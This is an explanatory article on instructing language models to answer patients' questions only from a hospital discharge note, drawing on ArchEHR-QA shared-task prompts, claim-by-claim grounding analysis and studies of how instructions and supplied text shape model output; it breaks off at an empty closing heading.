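# Restricting language models to the hospital note when they answer patients' questions: how the instruction works and which errors remain

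## Answering a patient's question from a hospital note

Question answering from electronic health records means using software to answer questions about a patient from that patient's medical record. Most of the older research was meant for clinicians looking something up, but a newer branch serves patients. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model gets a patient's question and a document from the hospital stay, called the source note, and drafts a reply. Developers commonly add a note-only instruction, which tells the model to answer from the source note alone, without outside medical knowledge or speculation.

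### Why patients write and why clinicians want help

Patients read their records and write to their clinicians through a patient portal, a secure website or app. *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes* (Salmi, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes a surge of messages in the United States after the COVID-19 pandemic and after the government began to enforce the information-blocking rule of the 21st Century Cures Act, which limits how far providers may withhold electronic records. US oncologists received an average of 10.0 messages a week from patients in 2019 and 13.4 in 2022, according to *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* (2025). *Taming the In-Basket* (2025) reports a steeper increase in primary care, 157% at the peak of the pandemic, and volumes have stayed well above the earlier level. Staffing and billing have mostly not kept pace, and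 clinicians often work through their inboxes outside regular hours, as *The Role of Measurement in Identifying High-Intensity Secure Message Senders* (2026) reports.

There is little evidence that giving clinicians a drafted answer to check saves them time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) cites a pilot of automatic drafts inside Epic, a widely used record system, in which workload did not measurably fall, and another study in which drafts often needed substantial revision.

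Patients have their own reasons to want such a tool. Salmi and colleagues write that patients forget much of what they hear at appointments and that the notes in the portal confuse some of them. In a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, 17% of US adults said they used a chatbot at least once a month to find health information.

### What the note contains

The usual source note is a discharge summary, which hospital doctors write when a patient leaves. It records why the patient came in, what the doctors found and did, how the stay went, and which medicines and appointments follow. Typical headings are "History of Present Illness" and "Brief Hospital Course". *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) used 500 such letters at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, each 1,000 to 3,000 words long and written in complex medical language.

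Clinicians write hospital notes for other clinicians, so the notes may omit information that patients need. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), the preprint that introduced ArchEHR-QA, a public dataset of patients' questions and hospital notes, includes an example. A relative of a 59-year-old man asks why surgeons operated on the man's aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The nine-sentence note excerpt covers the emergency transfer for a ruptured aneurysm, the repair with a 34-millimetre Dacron graft, two cardiac arrests, the later closing of the chest and abdomen, a feeding tube and the state of the wound. It doesn't explain what happens if a ruptured aorta isn't repaired. The note's writer had no reason to include this, since every clinician knows it, but it is a large part of the answer for the relative.

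Differences in wording are another obstacle. A patient may write "pelvic" where the note has "inferior perineal". *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) treats translating patients' questions into clinical terms as a central challenge for such tools.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it receives, the prompt, here contains the instructions, the question and the note. From the prompt the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

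p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The temperature, *T*, sets how random the draw is. In *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich ran everything on local Apple computers. They kept the default temperature of 0.7, at which a token that would be twice as likely as another at *T* = 1 becomes about 2.7 times as likely. They also kept a "top-p" value of 0.9, so the program drew only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%.

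Because the program draws tokens at random, the same note and question can produce slightly different answers on two runs. Xu and colleagues removed this randomness by having the program always take the most probable token, but that token can still be wrong.

The scores depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, including medical text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The parameters therefore hold a good deal of medical information from outside the note, and it affects every token. After the words "ruptured aortic aneurysm", a continuation about mortal danger is probable because so many training texts continue that way, even if the note does not. In ordinary generation, nothing marks whether a token came from the note or from training,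 and no step compares the finished sentence with the note. A statement with no basis in the prompt reads as fluently as one copied from it.

### Grounded claims and true claims

To judge an answer, a reviewer has to split it into claims, which are single statements that can each be checked against the note. A claim is grounded if the note states or entails it, contradicted if the note states or entails the opposite, and unsupported if nothing in the note settles whether it is true. Unsupported and contradicted claims are both hallucinations.

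A single sentence can contain both grounded and refuted claims. In another case from the preprint, a son or daughter asks whether the antibiotics that an 88-year-old woman received in hospital were necessary. According to the clinician's answer, staff noticed low oxygen levels, ordered a chest X-ray that pointed to pneumonia, and then gave her antibiotics. The language model Llama 4 answered that she got antibiotics for pneumonia, which is grounded, but added that the X-ray had indicated low oxygen levels. Soni and Demner-Fushman marked this second claim as refuted because, in the note, the low oxygen levels came before the X-ray. They also observed that a chest X-ray does not measure oxygen.

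Unsupported claims can seem less serious because many of them are true. The clinician who answered the aneurysm question wrote that a patient with such a rupture dies without immediate repair. This is medically sound but absent from the note, so the same sentence from a model under the note-only instruction would count as a hallucination, which here means a claim the note doesn't support.

A citation links a sentence in the answer to numbered sentences in the note, but it does not guarantee that they support the answer. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) defines grounding as citing such evidence. In one model answer in the aneurysm case, the surgeons operate to save the man's life after he had two cardiac arrests during the operation. The cited sentence mentions the arrests but does not give them as the reason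 for the surgery, and they could hardly have been the reason for an operation already under way. Under a stricter definition of grounding, the cited sentence must support the claim itself, and someone has to read both sentences to check that.

A grounded claim can still be false, because the note can be wrong. In a case about a blocked bile duct in the 2025 overview, the clinician's version of the question refers to the patient as "him", while the note mentions "her biliary stent". A reply that uses "her" is grounded, but it is wrong if the patient is a man. A reviewer can tell from the note and the answer whether a claim is grounded, but has to check other records or ask the patient to find out whether it is true.

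### ArchEHR-QA: questions, notes and answers

Soni and Demner-Fushman, both at the US National Library of Medicine, built ArchEHR-QA because no public collection held patients' questions together with their records. They combined two unrelated sources. The questions come from posts on the health forum HealthCareMagic, and the notes come from two public databases of deidentified hospital records, MIMIC-III (intensive care) and MIMIC-IV (emergency department).

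In the published version of *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) describe how they matched posts to hospital notes. They filtered the posts for words such as "admitted" and "ICU", read the remaining posts, and used a search algorithm to find ten candidate discharge summaries for each. They then picked the notes that could answer the question by hand and edited the post to fit, for example by changing an age or replacing "mother" with "father", but left the notes unchanged. The person who asks is therefore never the person in the record, which may explain why "him" and "her" appear in the same case.

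For each pair, the annotators wrote a short version of the question as a clinician would ask it and labelled every note sentence as essential, supplementary or not relevant. The answer must use the essential sentences, while supplementary sentences support it but could be left out. These labels involve judgement. Clinicians reviewed 3,450 of them and agreed with 77.1%, and another reviewer then agreed with 84.7% of the clinicians' versions. In both rounds, the most common change was from essential to supplementary.

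The annotators also cut paragraphs in which no sentence was relevant, so the model receives only an excerpt of the note. The excerpts average 381 words and 26 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential, 5.2 supplementary and 14.0 not relevant. Judging by the Lausanne letters, this task is easier than it would be in a hospital.

Licensed clinicians then wrote reference answers of about 75 words, with citations. Under their guidelines, they had to stay within the discharge summary and infer nothing that it does not state. The aneurysm answer shows that they did not always do so, and Soni and Demner-Fushman warn that some of its sentences may be unsupported. A model that keeps strictly to the note may therefore score lower for leaving out what the clinician added.

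The first paper describes 134 cases, 104 from intensive care and 30 from the emergency department. The current release, which Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) document in *ArchEHR-QA*, has 167: 20 for development, 100 for testing and 47 further test cases for 2026. The new cases are harder in at least one respect, because their excerpts average 497 words by Yurt and colleagues' count, compared with 321 in the development set. Teams tune their prompts on the development set, and its 20 cases are a small basis for choosing between prompts.

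### The shared tasks and their scores

A shared task is a public competition where teams test their systems on the same hidden cases. The first ArchEHR-QA task, in 2025, drew 29 teams and 75 submitted systems, which had to answer each question with citations. On the task page, the organisers limited models to the supplied questions and note excerpts, though they acknowledged that some questions go beyond the note and some may need world knowledge. They asked for answers in a professional register and left translation into lay language for a later step.

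In their call for ArchEHR-QA 2026, the organisers divided the work into four subtasks. In Subtask 1 a system rewrites the patient's message as a clinician's question of at most 15 words. In Subtask 2 it selects the smallest set of note sentences that supports an answer. In Subtask 3 it writes the answer, which must be based on the note excerpt and be at most 75 words long. In Subtask 4 it links each sentence of a clinician's answer to the note sentences that support it.

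Hardly any of the official scores counts hallucinations, and a worked example makes this plain. The 2025 "factuality" score compares the sentences that an answer cites with the sentences labelled essential. Precision *P* is the share of cited sentences that are essential, recall *R* is the share of essential sentences that the answer cites, and the score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). In the bile-duct case, sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential. The sample answer in the overview cites 1, 3, 7 and 8. Two of its four citations are right and it finds two of the four essential sentences, so P, R and F1 are all 0.5. (The organisers pool the counts over all cases, but the arithmetic is the same.)

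The system cites sentence 3 for its claim that medication was not enough to flush out the stones, but that sentence reports only pus in the duct and a recommendation to continue an antibiotic. If the system had made the same unsupported claim without a citation, precision would have risen to two thirds and F1 to 0.57. The organisers had warned on their page that scoring may ignore unsupported sentences.

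In 2026, answers in Subtask 3 receive no such citation score. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) lists six automatic measures that compare them with the clinician's answer, most of which reward shared words, similar meaning or shared medical terms. One of the six, AlignScore, uses a trained model to estimate how far one text supports another. Because it checks each answer against the clinician's answer, a claim that the note fully supports can score badly if the clinician did not mention it. AlignScore could test grounding if it checked each answer against the note instead.

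### Why hospitals run the models themselves

Much of this research uses models that a hospital can run on its own machines, and researchers most often cite privacy law as the reason. Health records fall under HIPAA in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union. Xu and colleagues could not send patient data to any outside service. Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) also cite GDPR in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* and test models suitable for local use, including MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google.

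The law does not rule out the cloud altogether, though some papers imply that it does. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) says that outside processing depends on institutional review, contractual safeguards and regulatory compliance. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running language models locally, mentions the business associate agreement, a US contract that allows a hospital to use a cloud model for health data. Unlike a large university hospital, a small rural one may not have lawyers to handle this.

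The cost argument for buying a server instead of paying for a cloud model depends on volume. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) estimates that a mid-sized hospital sending 648,000 requests a day would pay $900,000 a year for a cloud model, against a single payment of $150,000 for a server. The server figure covers only hardware. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026), from a German university hospital, includes system engineering and energy as well. The assumed traffic also looks very high. At the Brussels hospital of Griot and colleagues, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, roughly a hundred a day. Even at ten requests per conversation, that is several hundred times less than the estimate assumes, and the saving on cloud fees would fall far short of the server's price.

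A local model also has the advantage of staying the same until the hospital changes it, whereas a vendor can alter or withdraw a cloud model, as *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) points out. This matters a good deal to a hospital that has tested a prompt against one particular model.

Hardware then limits the size of the model. A small model has up to about 10 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary notebook computer. A mid-sized model has about 10 to 120 billion and needs a stronger machine, but one that a hospital can own. All the parameters must fit in memory. At two bytes each, 4 billion parameters take 8 gigabytes and 117 billion take 234. Yurt and colleagues used compressed versions of their larger models, at about half a byte per parameter. This reduces OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, to roughly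 60 gigabytes. That is too much for their 48-gigabyte MacBook, so they ran it on a desktop Mac with 96 gigabytes. The model is fast for its size because it uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, but the rest must still be in memory.

Griot and colleagues' hospital paid $400,000 for a server and runs a model of 235 billion parameters on it, a price they call out of reach for most hospitals. They estimate that hardware for smaller models costs under $50,000. According to the studies that *HARISSA* cites, smaller models do worse mainly on hard questions that need specialised knowledge or several steps of reasoning. A source note supplies many of the specialised facts, so a small model should be less handicapped when it answers from a note than when it answers open-ended medical questions. It still has to connect a worried relative's message to the right sentences in the note, and a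 hospital that keeps everything on its own machine can't pass difficult cases to a cloud model.

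## What the instruction tells the model, rule by rule

Yurt and colleagues published the note-only prompt that produced their best answers in the 2026 task. It gives the model a role ("clinical documentation assistant"), a one-sentence task description and eight short rules, but no worked examples.

### The Munich prompt

The task sentence requires the answer to use "ONLY the information explicitly stated" in the note excerpt. The first rule is looser and allows any fact "supported by" the excerpt. Another rule bans speculation and inference "beyond what is documented", which seems to leave room for inference that stays within the documentation. For example, a note that gives the dates of two operations supports a claim about the number of days between them but does not explicitly state that number. The prompt does not rank these three standards, so the model's output may follow any of them.

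Each of the more specific rules targets a particular kind of error. The examples below come from other systems, so they illustrate the errors but don't test the Munich prompt.

**Outside medical knowledge.** This ban targets claims that the model draws from its training. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) includes an answer about the 88-year-old woman's antibiotics that medical students rated best on all three of their scales. The answer contains the claim that untreated pneumonia could have led to complications, citing the note's sentence about the chest X-ray. The claim is medically sound, but that sentence does not contain it, so the answer would break the Munich rule. In a more worrying case from Jonker and colleagues, their model correctly identified a patient's cirrhosis but added two complications, portal gastropathy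 and Budd-Chiari syndrome, that the note did not support. Both are plausible in someone with liver disease, and a patient would have no reason to doubt them.

**Speculation and inference.** This rule forbids guesses about the individual patient, such as why the doctors acted or what will happen next. Another answer about the same antibiotics says they were a precaution against infection after the head injury, but the note gives pneumonia as the reason. The rule also covers hedged guesses. In the aneurysm case, Llama 4 wrote that the rupture "likely posed an immediate threat to the patient's life". The note records an emergency repair but no estimate of the danger.

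**A limited answer where the note falls short.** If the note does not fully answer the question, the model is instructed to give "a faithful response limited to the documented information". This should stop the model from filling the gap, but it does not require the model to tell the patient that there is a gap, so an answer that silently skips half the question still complies. The rule also does not prevent the model from wrongly claiming that information is missing from the note. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes an answer in which Llama 4 claimed that the note gave no specific order for taking the medicines, although the note contained instructions for a dexamethasone taper, a stepwise reduction of a steroid dose.

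The limit of **at most 75 words** comes from the task. On the ArchEHR-QA page, the organisers justify it with their early experiments and with older research in which users preferred answers of about a paragraph. It helps against hallucination only indirectly, because a shorter answer contains fewer claims. It may also cause some errors, since the model has to fit several facts into one sentence. This seems to be why Llama 4 wrote that an X-ray "indicated low oxygen levels".

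The remaining rules concern form. They require a professional tone and forbid citations and any mention of the instructions. The ban on citations makes sense in a competition where linking answers to evidence is a separate subtask, but in a hospital it would leave the reviewing clinician without references to the note. A simple program can count the words and detect citation marks, but checking compliance with the rules on content requires comparing the answer with the note.

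### Exact wording and stacked prohibitions

Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, start from a similar prompt, which they wrote for OpenAI's cloud model GPT-4.1. Like the Munich version, it bans outside knowledge and speculation, but it also bans "generic advice". Unlike the Munich version, it requires the model to reuse the note's exact clinical wording as far as possible and to answer the patient's question directly in the last sentence.

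Copying guards against paraphrasing errors. A sentence copied whole from the note is always grounded, though it may be useless. One baseline system in the dataset paper copies the note sentences most similar to the question. For the aneurysm question, it returned three grounded sentences, but the last one reports that the man went to intensive care with an open chest, which has no bearing on why the surgeons operated. Copying only part of a sentence is riskier, because losing a "no" or "likely" changes the meaning. Copied text also keeps abbreviations such as "LFTs" and "INR", and a later step that turns them into plain language could introduce paraphrasing errors.

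By contrast, when the note lacks the answer, the model can follow the rule about the last sentence only by inventing something. Unlike the Munich prompt, this one doesn't say what to do in that case. The printed text is a starting point, however, which an optimisation program called MIPROv2 then refined. The program also selected worked examples, and it was guided by a language model that graded the answers for faithfulness, among other qualities.

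Majeedi and colleagues also generate five answers to each question and merge them with a second prompt, which keeps only the claims that recur consistently. This should remove an invented claim that appears in only one answer, but it will not remove one that the model produces every time because its training makes the claim probable. The merging prompt requires the final answer to be strictly grounded in the note, but as printed it lists only the question and the five answers as inputs, so the model would have no note to compare them with.

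Jonker and colleagues wrote eleven answer prompts. Some contain one or two worked examples, and one tells the model to pick out the relevant note sentences silently before it writes. The strictest gives the model the role of a "clinical auditor" and tells it, "Do NOT infer, generalize, explain, justify, speculate". These prohibitions were meant to discourage creative writing, but patients often want an explanation. "Why did they do this surgery?" can't be answered without explaining something. Presumably the prompt forbids only explanations that the model comes up with itself, but the wording would have to make that explicit. The Munich wording handles this better because it lets the model pass on an explanation that the note contains.

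Adding prohibitions can also make the output worse. When the same team had models rewrite patients' questions, the combined rules interfered with one another, and the models sometimes ignored some of them or left out key terms. The team did not report this problem for answers, where all eleven prompts scored about the same. For the competition, the team submitted answers from prompts with worked examples and left out the auditor.

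### A formal version of the rule

The content rules reduce to one condition. Let D be the note and let the answer consist of the claims c₁ to cₖ. Then:

the answer keeps to D if and only if D ⊨ cᵢ for every i from 1 to k

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". D entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation where all the sentences of D are true.

The condition covers every claim, so one ungrounded claim breaks it. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being grounded, an answer with four claims has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of keeping to the note, and an answer with eight claims has about a 66% chance. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows why a word limit can help. An empty answer also satisfies the condition, so a prompt has to require the model to answer the question too.

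Human raters may apply a much weaker standard than the note-only rule. In the rubric that Soni and Demner-Fushman gave their medical students, an answer uses the evidence if "at least one assertion" is supported by the note or inferred from it. General medical knowledge has a separate scale, and correct knowledge does not count as a fault. An answer with one claim supported by the note and five true claims without such support could therefore score well while breaking the note-only rule five times.

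Statements about what the note leaves out need separate treatment. No sentence in the note entails "The note does not mention a follow-up appointment," so the model has nothing to cite, and a reviewer has to read the whole note to check the claim. The claim may also be true of the excerpt that the model received but false of the full discharge summary.

A bigger difficulty is that a hospital note entails very little without background knowledge. Even reading "renal" as "kidney" requires knowing what the word means. In practice, the test is whether the note and some background knowledge together entail the claim, and none of these prompts specifies which knowledge is allowed. If none is allowed, hardly anything except copied text passes, but if everything in a medical textbook is allowed, the ban on outside knowledge has no effect. A reasonable compromise, which settles many cases but not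 all, is to allow ordinary language, arithmetic and the standard meanings of medical terms, but no facts about how diseases and treatments behave.

### Where entailment is unclear

**Lay paraphrase.** In the antibiotics case, the clinician's answer replaces the note's "pneumonia" with "lung infection". This is safe because "lung infection" is the broader term. Replacing "lung infection" with "pneumonia" would not be safe, since a lung infection need not be pneumonia.

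A worked example in the guidelines for the medical students shows how hard such judgements can be. A friend asks whether a patient's setback after viral meningitis is normal, and the answer attributes it to viral meningitis, "which can have a fluctuating course". The guidelines classify this as refuted by the note, on the grounds that the doctors had ruled out viral meningitis and settled on aseptic meningitis. That verdict looks too harsh. Aseptic meningitis is a broader category in which viruses are the most common cause, and the printed excerpt describes the illness as "likely caused by a virus". The tests ruled out bacteria, Lyme disease and only one virus, herpes simplex. The answer's mistake was to leave out "likely". The guidelines also say the answer adds no outside knowledge, which looks too lenient because the excerpt doesn't mention a fluctuating course.

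**Arithmetic on dates.** In the aneurysm note, the first operation took place on 20 January and the chest was closed on 22 January, so a claim that the chest stayed open for two days needs only subtraction. Other calculations depend on how days are counted. In the bile-duct note, the patient's second procedure falls on "hospital day 4 (post-procedure day 3)". The first procedure took place on hospital day 1 if that day counts as day 0, or on hospital day 2 if it counts as day 1, and it is unclear from the note which count was used.

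**A cause implied by the order of events.** Words such as "so", "due to" and "for this" state a cause, but the order of events alone does not. The antibiotics note contains an example of each: "We started IV antibiotics for this right away, and you improved." "For this" gives the reason for the antibiotics, but the sentence does not state that they caused the improvement, however likely that is. The clinician who wrote the reference answer misread the same sentence in another way, writing that the patient improved right away, when "right away" describes how quickly the staff started treatment.

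Such slips occur even in answers meant as examples. The sample aneurysm answer on the ArchEHR-QA page attributes the long hospital stay to the severity of the rupture and the complexity of the surgery. The note records both but doesn't explain the length of the stay. The clinician's answer in the dataset paper calls the operation absolutely necessary "because the patient arrested twice during the operation", the same mistake Llama 4 made with the cardiac arrests.

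**Expansion of an abbreviation.** The meningitis note lists the first drugs as "vanc/ctx/acyclovir". Clinicians use "ctx" for the antibiotics ceftriaxone and cefotaxime, and for the cancer drug cyclophosphamide. A later sentence in the excerpt names ceftriaxone in full, so the meaning is clear from the note alone. Without that sentence, expanding "ctx" to ceftriaxone would require outside knowledge of what doctors usually give for suspected meningitis, even if the expansion is almost certainly right.

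**Something that only the patient said.** The patient's message is part of the model's input but not the note. ArchEHR-QA lets the model use both, while the Munich prompt allows only the note. If only the patient mentioned the 15 days, the sentence "You spent 15 days in intensive care" could therefore comply with the ArchEHR-QA rule but break the Munich one. The stricter rule makes sense because patients misremember things, and a reply from the hospital can make their recollection look like part of the record. The model can avoid this by attributing the information to the patient, as in "You write that you spent 15 days in intensive care".

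### The bile-duct answer, claim by claim

The case in Soni and colleagues' 2025 overview combines several of these problems. The patient had sludge in the bile duct and was taking Udiliv, a brand of ursodeoxycholic acid, which doctors use to dissolve some gallstones. A doctor advised ERCP, in which a specialist passes a flexible camera through the mouth to the opening of the bile duct and works on the duct from there. The patient asked whether medication could have flushed out the sludge instead and whether ERCP was the only cure.

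The note excerpt has eight sentences. They cover two procedures:

- In the first ERCP, doctors placed a stent, a small tube, to drain a blockage caused by stones and sludge (sentence 1). They removed no stones because the patient's INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was too high (2). Pus was draining from the duct, and the recommendation afterwards was to stay on intravenous Zosyn, an antibiotic, for at least a week (3). Staff stopped a second antibiotic (4).
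- The patient returned for another ERCP because liver tests and bilirubin kept rising (5). Stones and sludge had blocked the stent (6). With the INR back to normal, doctors widened the duct's opening and took out several stones and the stent (7). A final X-ray with contrast dye showed no remaining gaps (8).

The sample system answer has three sentences, which break down into ten claims.

| Claim in the answer | Cited | What the note contains | Verdict |
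|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors recommended ERCP | 1 | Nothing; this comes from the patient's message | Unsupported |
| Stones and sludge blocked the duct | 1 | The same statement, in sentence 1 | Grounded |
| The reason for ERCP was that medication alone might not clear the blockage | 1 | No reason for choosing ERCP and no drug for stones or sludge | Unsupported |
| ERCP allowed direct visualisation | 1, 7, 8 | Findings made during ERCP and an X-ray image | Borderline |
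| It allowed stenting | 1, 7, 8 | Placement of a stent, in sentence 1 | Grounded |
| It allowed removal of stones | 1, 7, 8 | Removal of several stones, in sentence 7 | Grounded |
| It allowed removal of sludge | 1, 7, 8 | Removal of stones and a blocked stent; a clear X-ray | Borderline |
| The patient received Zosyn | 3 | A recommendation to "remain on" it | Grounded |
| Zosyn served to manage infection | 3 | Pus and the drug in one sentence, but no stated purpose | Borderline |
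| Medication was not sufficient to flush out the sludge and stones | 3 | Nothing about using medication for this | Unsupported |

The answer's first sentence is the one that replies to the patient, but the note doesn't support its central claim. The system cites sentence 1 of the note, which begins when the ERCP is already under way. That sentence gives the purpose of the stent but doesn't mention the choice between a procedure and medication.

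The middle sentence is mostly grounded, but it refers to "the procedure" as if there had been only one. There were two, and the first removed no stones. The system does not cite sentence 2, which records this.

Sentence 3 does not by itself support the claim about medication in the last sentence. Sentences 5 and 6 could lend it some support, because they show that stones and sludge were still present three days after the first procedure. If the patient stayed on Zosyn as recommended, the drug had evidently not cleared them. But "not sufficient" implies that someone had expected it to, and nothing in the note indicates that Zosyn was given for that purpose. The patient had asked about Udiliv, which the note never mentions, and the answer in effect substitutes a different drug. A patient could easily conclude that the doctors had tried to treat the stones with medicine and failed.

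An earlier sample answer to the same case, on the task page, contains nearly the same error. It claims that doctors removed stones, "which medications alone could not have achieved", and cites sentence 7, which records only the removal. The error probably arises because the question is about medication but the note has no information on medication for stones, so a fluent answer has to include a claim from outside the note.

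Instructions about citations can add errors. In their separate prompt for linking answers to evidence, Majeedi and colleagues require at least one note sentence for every answer sentence. If none offers direct support, the model must choose the closest one and give it a low confidence score. The team later discards links with an average confidence below 0.9, which should remove most of these. Without this filter, the rule would routinely attach citations to unsupported claims. Yurt and colleagues tell their model to return an empty list when it finds no evidence.

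The clinician's reference answer omits medication and describes the two procedures, but it opens with the claim that doctors recommended ERCP to place a stent. This wrongly presents something done during the procedure as the reason for it.

A 63-word answer can keep to the note: "The note does not state why your doctors chose ERCP instead of medication, and it does not mention Udiliv. Stones and sludge were blocking your bile duct, so doctors placed a stent to drain it. Your liver tests and bilirubin kept rising, and a second ERCP showed that stones and sludge had blocked the stent. Doctors then removed the stent and several stones." The first sentence of this answer is true of the eight-sentence excerpt, but someone would have to read the rest of the discharge summary to find out whether it is also true of the patient's record.

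## How the instruction acts inside the model, and why it does not bind

The note-only instruction is ordinary text in the prompt, which the model processes together with the question and the note. The instruction changes the probability of each possible next word, an effect researchers call conditioning. Enforcing the instruction would require a separate step that rejects any word or sentence the note does not support, and ordinary text generation has no such step.

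### From the instruction to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer updates. Each layer has two kinds of components, attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so when the model is about to write a drug's name, a head can copy it from the note. Feed-forward blocks process one token at a time and supply much of the knowledge the model stored in training. Both add their results to the same hidden state. After the last layer, the hidden state determines the score of each possible next token.

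Attention heads carry information from the instruction to the position where the model is generating the next word. If training has worked as intended, this information raises the scores of words that the note supports and lowers the scores of others. The instruction does not change the parameters of the feed-forward blocks, so the medical knowledge stored there still contributes to the answer.

The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so no instruction can rule a word out completely. A sampling setting can, and the top-p value of 0.9 that Yurt and colleagues used drops the least likely words at each step, which may include unsupported ones. But this cut-off depends only on probability, so it can also drop a well-supported but unusual word and keep an unsupported word to which the model gives a high probability.

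An early error can also lead to others, because the model bases each new word partly on what it has already written. Once it has written "to prevent complications such as", it has to name a complication next, whether or not the note contains one.

A program could enforce a stricter rule, that the model answer only in quotations from the note, by allowing only tokens that continue a copied passage. No comparably simple program can decide whether a paraphrase follows from the note, so another model or a person has to check that.

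### Training gives the instruction its force

A model trained just to predict text may continue an instruction with more instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests and good replies, a step called instruction training. How strongly an instruction to use only the hospital note limits the model depends on these examples.

In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question with two versions of a passage, one containing the answer and one without the key information. They instructed the models to answer "based only on the provided contexts", not to guess, and to write "I don't know" if the contexts were insufficient. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B still answered 49% of the questions whose passage lacked the answer.

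The team then trained copies of this model on different mixtures of examples and tested them with the same prompt. A copy trained only on answerable questions answered more than 99% of the unanswerable ones. A copy trained only on unanswerable questions answered 5% of the unanswerable ones, but it also refused 74% of the questions whose passage contained the answer. A copy trained on equal shares of both answered 13% of the unanswerable questions and refused 14% of the answerable ones.

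Training can also teach a model to rely on the wrong cue. In one experiment, the answerable training examples all required combining several facts, while the unanswerable ones came from a dataset of simpler questions. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 63% of the unanswerable questions of the harder type and refused 62% of the answerable questions of the simpler type. It had apparently learned to use the type of question to decide whether to answer. The passages came mostly from Wikipedia, and it is uncertain how well behavior learned on them carries over to discharge summaries.

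Ordinary instruction training may weaken a model's use of supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three collections of training examples and found that few of the examples had answers that depend on text from the user. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a related finding by Goyal and colleagues that further training on questions a model can already answer from memory makes it rely more on memory.

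The effect also differs between developers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, then asked about it without specifying whether to answer from the statement or from memory. Training after the basic text-prediction stage lowered the share of answers from memory by 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 models, but raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

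Developers can train a model to use supplied text. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports experiments with this training on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in four fields, including health. Accuracy rose when the passage supported the correct answer, and generally fell when the passage was missing or wrong. For a note-only task, the drop in accuracy with wrong passages is partly intended, since the model is supposed to follow the note even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

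### How far the instruction moves the output

In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) measured the effects of the instruction and the passage separately in six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They prompted each model to answer using the passage, then recalculated the probability of the words in its answer with one part of the prompt changed. They either replaced the instruction with an instruction to ignore the passage, or kept the instruction and substituted a passage from a different question.

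Changing the passage lowered the log-probability of the answer's words more than reversing the instruction did, by a median factor of 22 across the six models. With ordinary reading-comprehension passages, the wrong passage made a word of the answer about 310 times less likely on average, and the reversed instruction made it about 1.1 times less likely.

The instruction mattered more where the passage contradicted something the model had learned. In those cases, reversing the instruction changed the odds between the passage's answer and the memorised answer by a factor of at least four in every model. Most words in an answer follow from the passage and the grammar whatever the instruction is, and the instruction makes a difference mainly at the few words where the passage and the model's memory disagree.

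Even with that instruction, the model often failed to answer from the passage. In one altered passage, Paige O'Hara played Captain Phasma in a Star Wars film, but Llama-3.1-8B answered Gwendoline Christie, who actually played the role. A stricter instruction, to use only the passage even if it contradicts what the model learned in training, raised the average score on such altered passages from 56.9 to 60.3 out of 100. It raised the score on a second test, with multiple-choice questions, by 1.2 points.

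Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, got far better compliance from five large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document" and banned prior knowledge, all five models gave the document's false answer practically every time. When the prompt provided the same document but told them to use their own knowledge instead, they gave the false answer in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

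Differences in the documents and in model size could explain the gap between the two studies. Jeripity Venkata's "document" was a single sentence that stated the answer outright. Lee and colleagues used longer passages with one name replaced, so the rest of the text still fitted the true answer. Their models were also much smaller. A hospital note is closer to the longer passages, though neither study used medical text.

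Both studies also tested passages that contain an answer, whereas a hospital note may contain none. All 39 models tested by Zhang and colleagues sometimes gave the correct answer even when the key information was missing. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, but one comparison suggests that others came from memory. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained only on answerable questions attempted nearly every question. It gave the missing answer 30% of the time when that answer was a real fact, and under 2% of the time when it was fictitious.

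### Supplied text and stored knowledge inside the network

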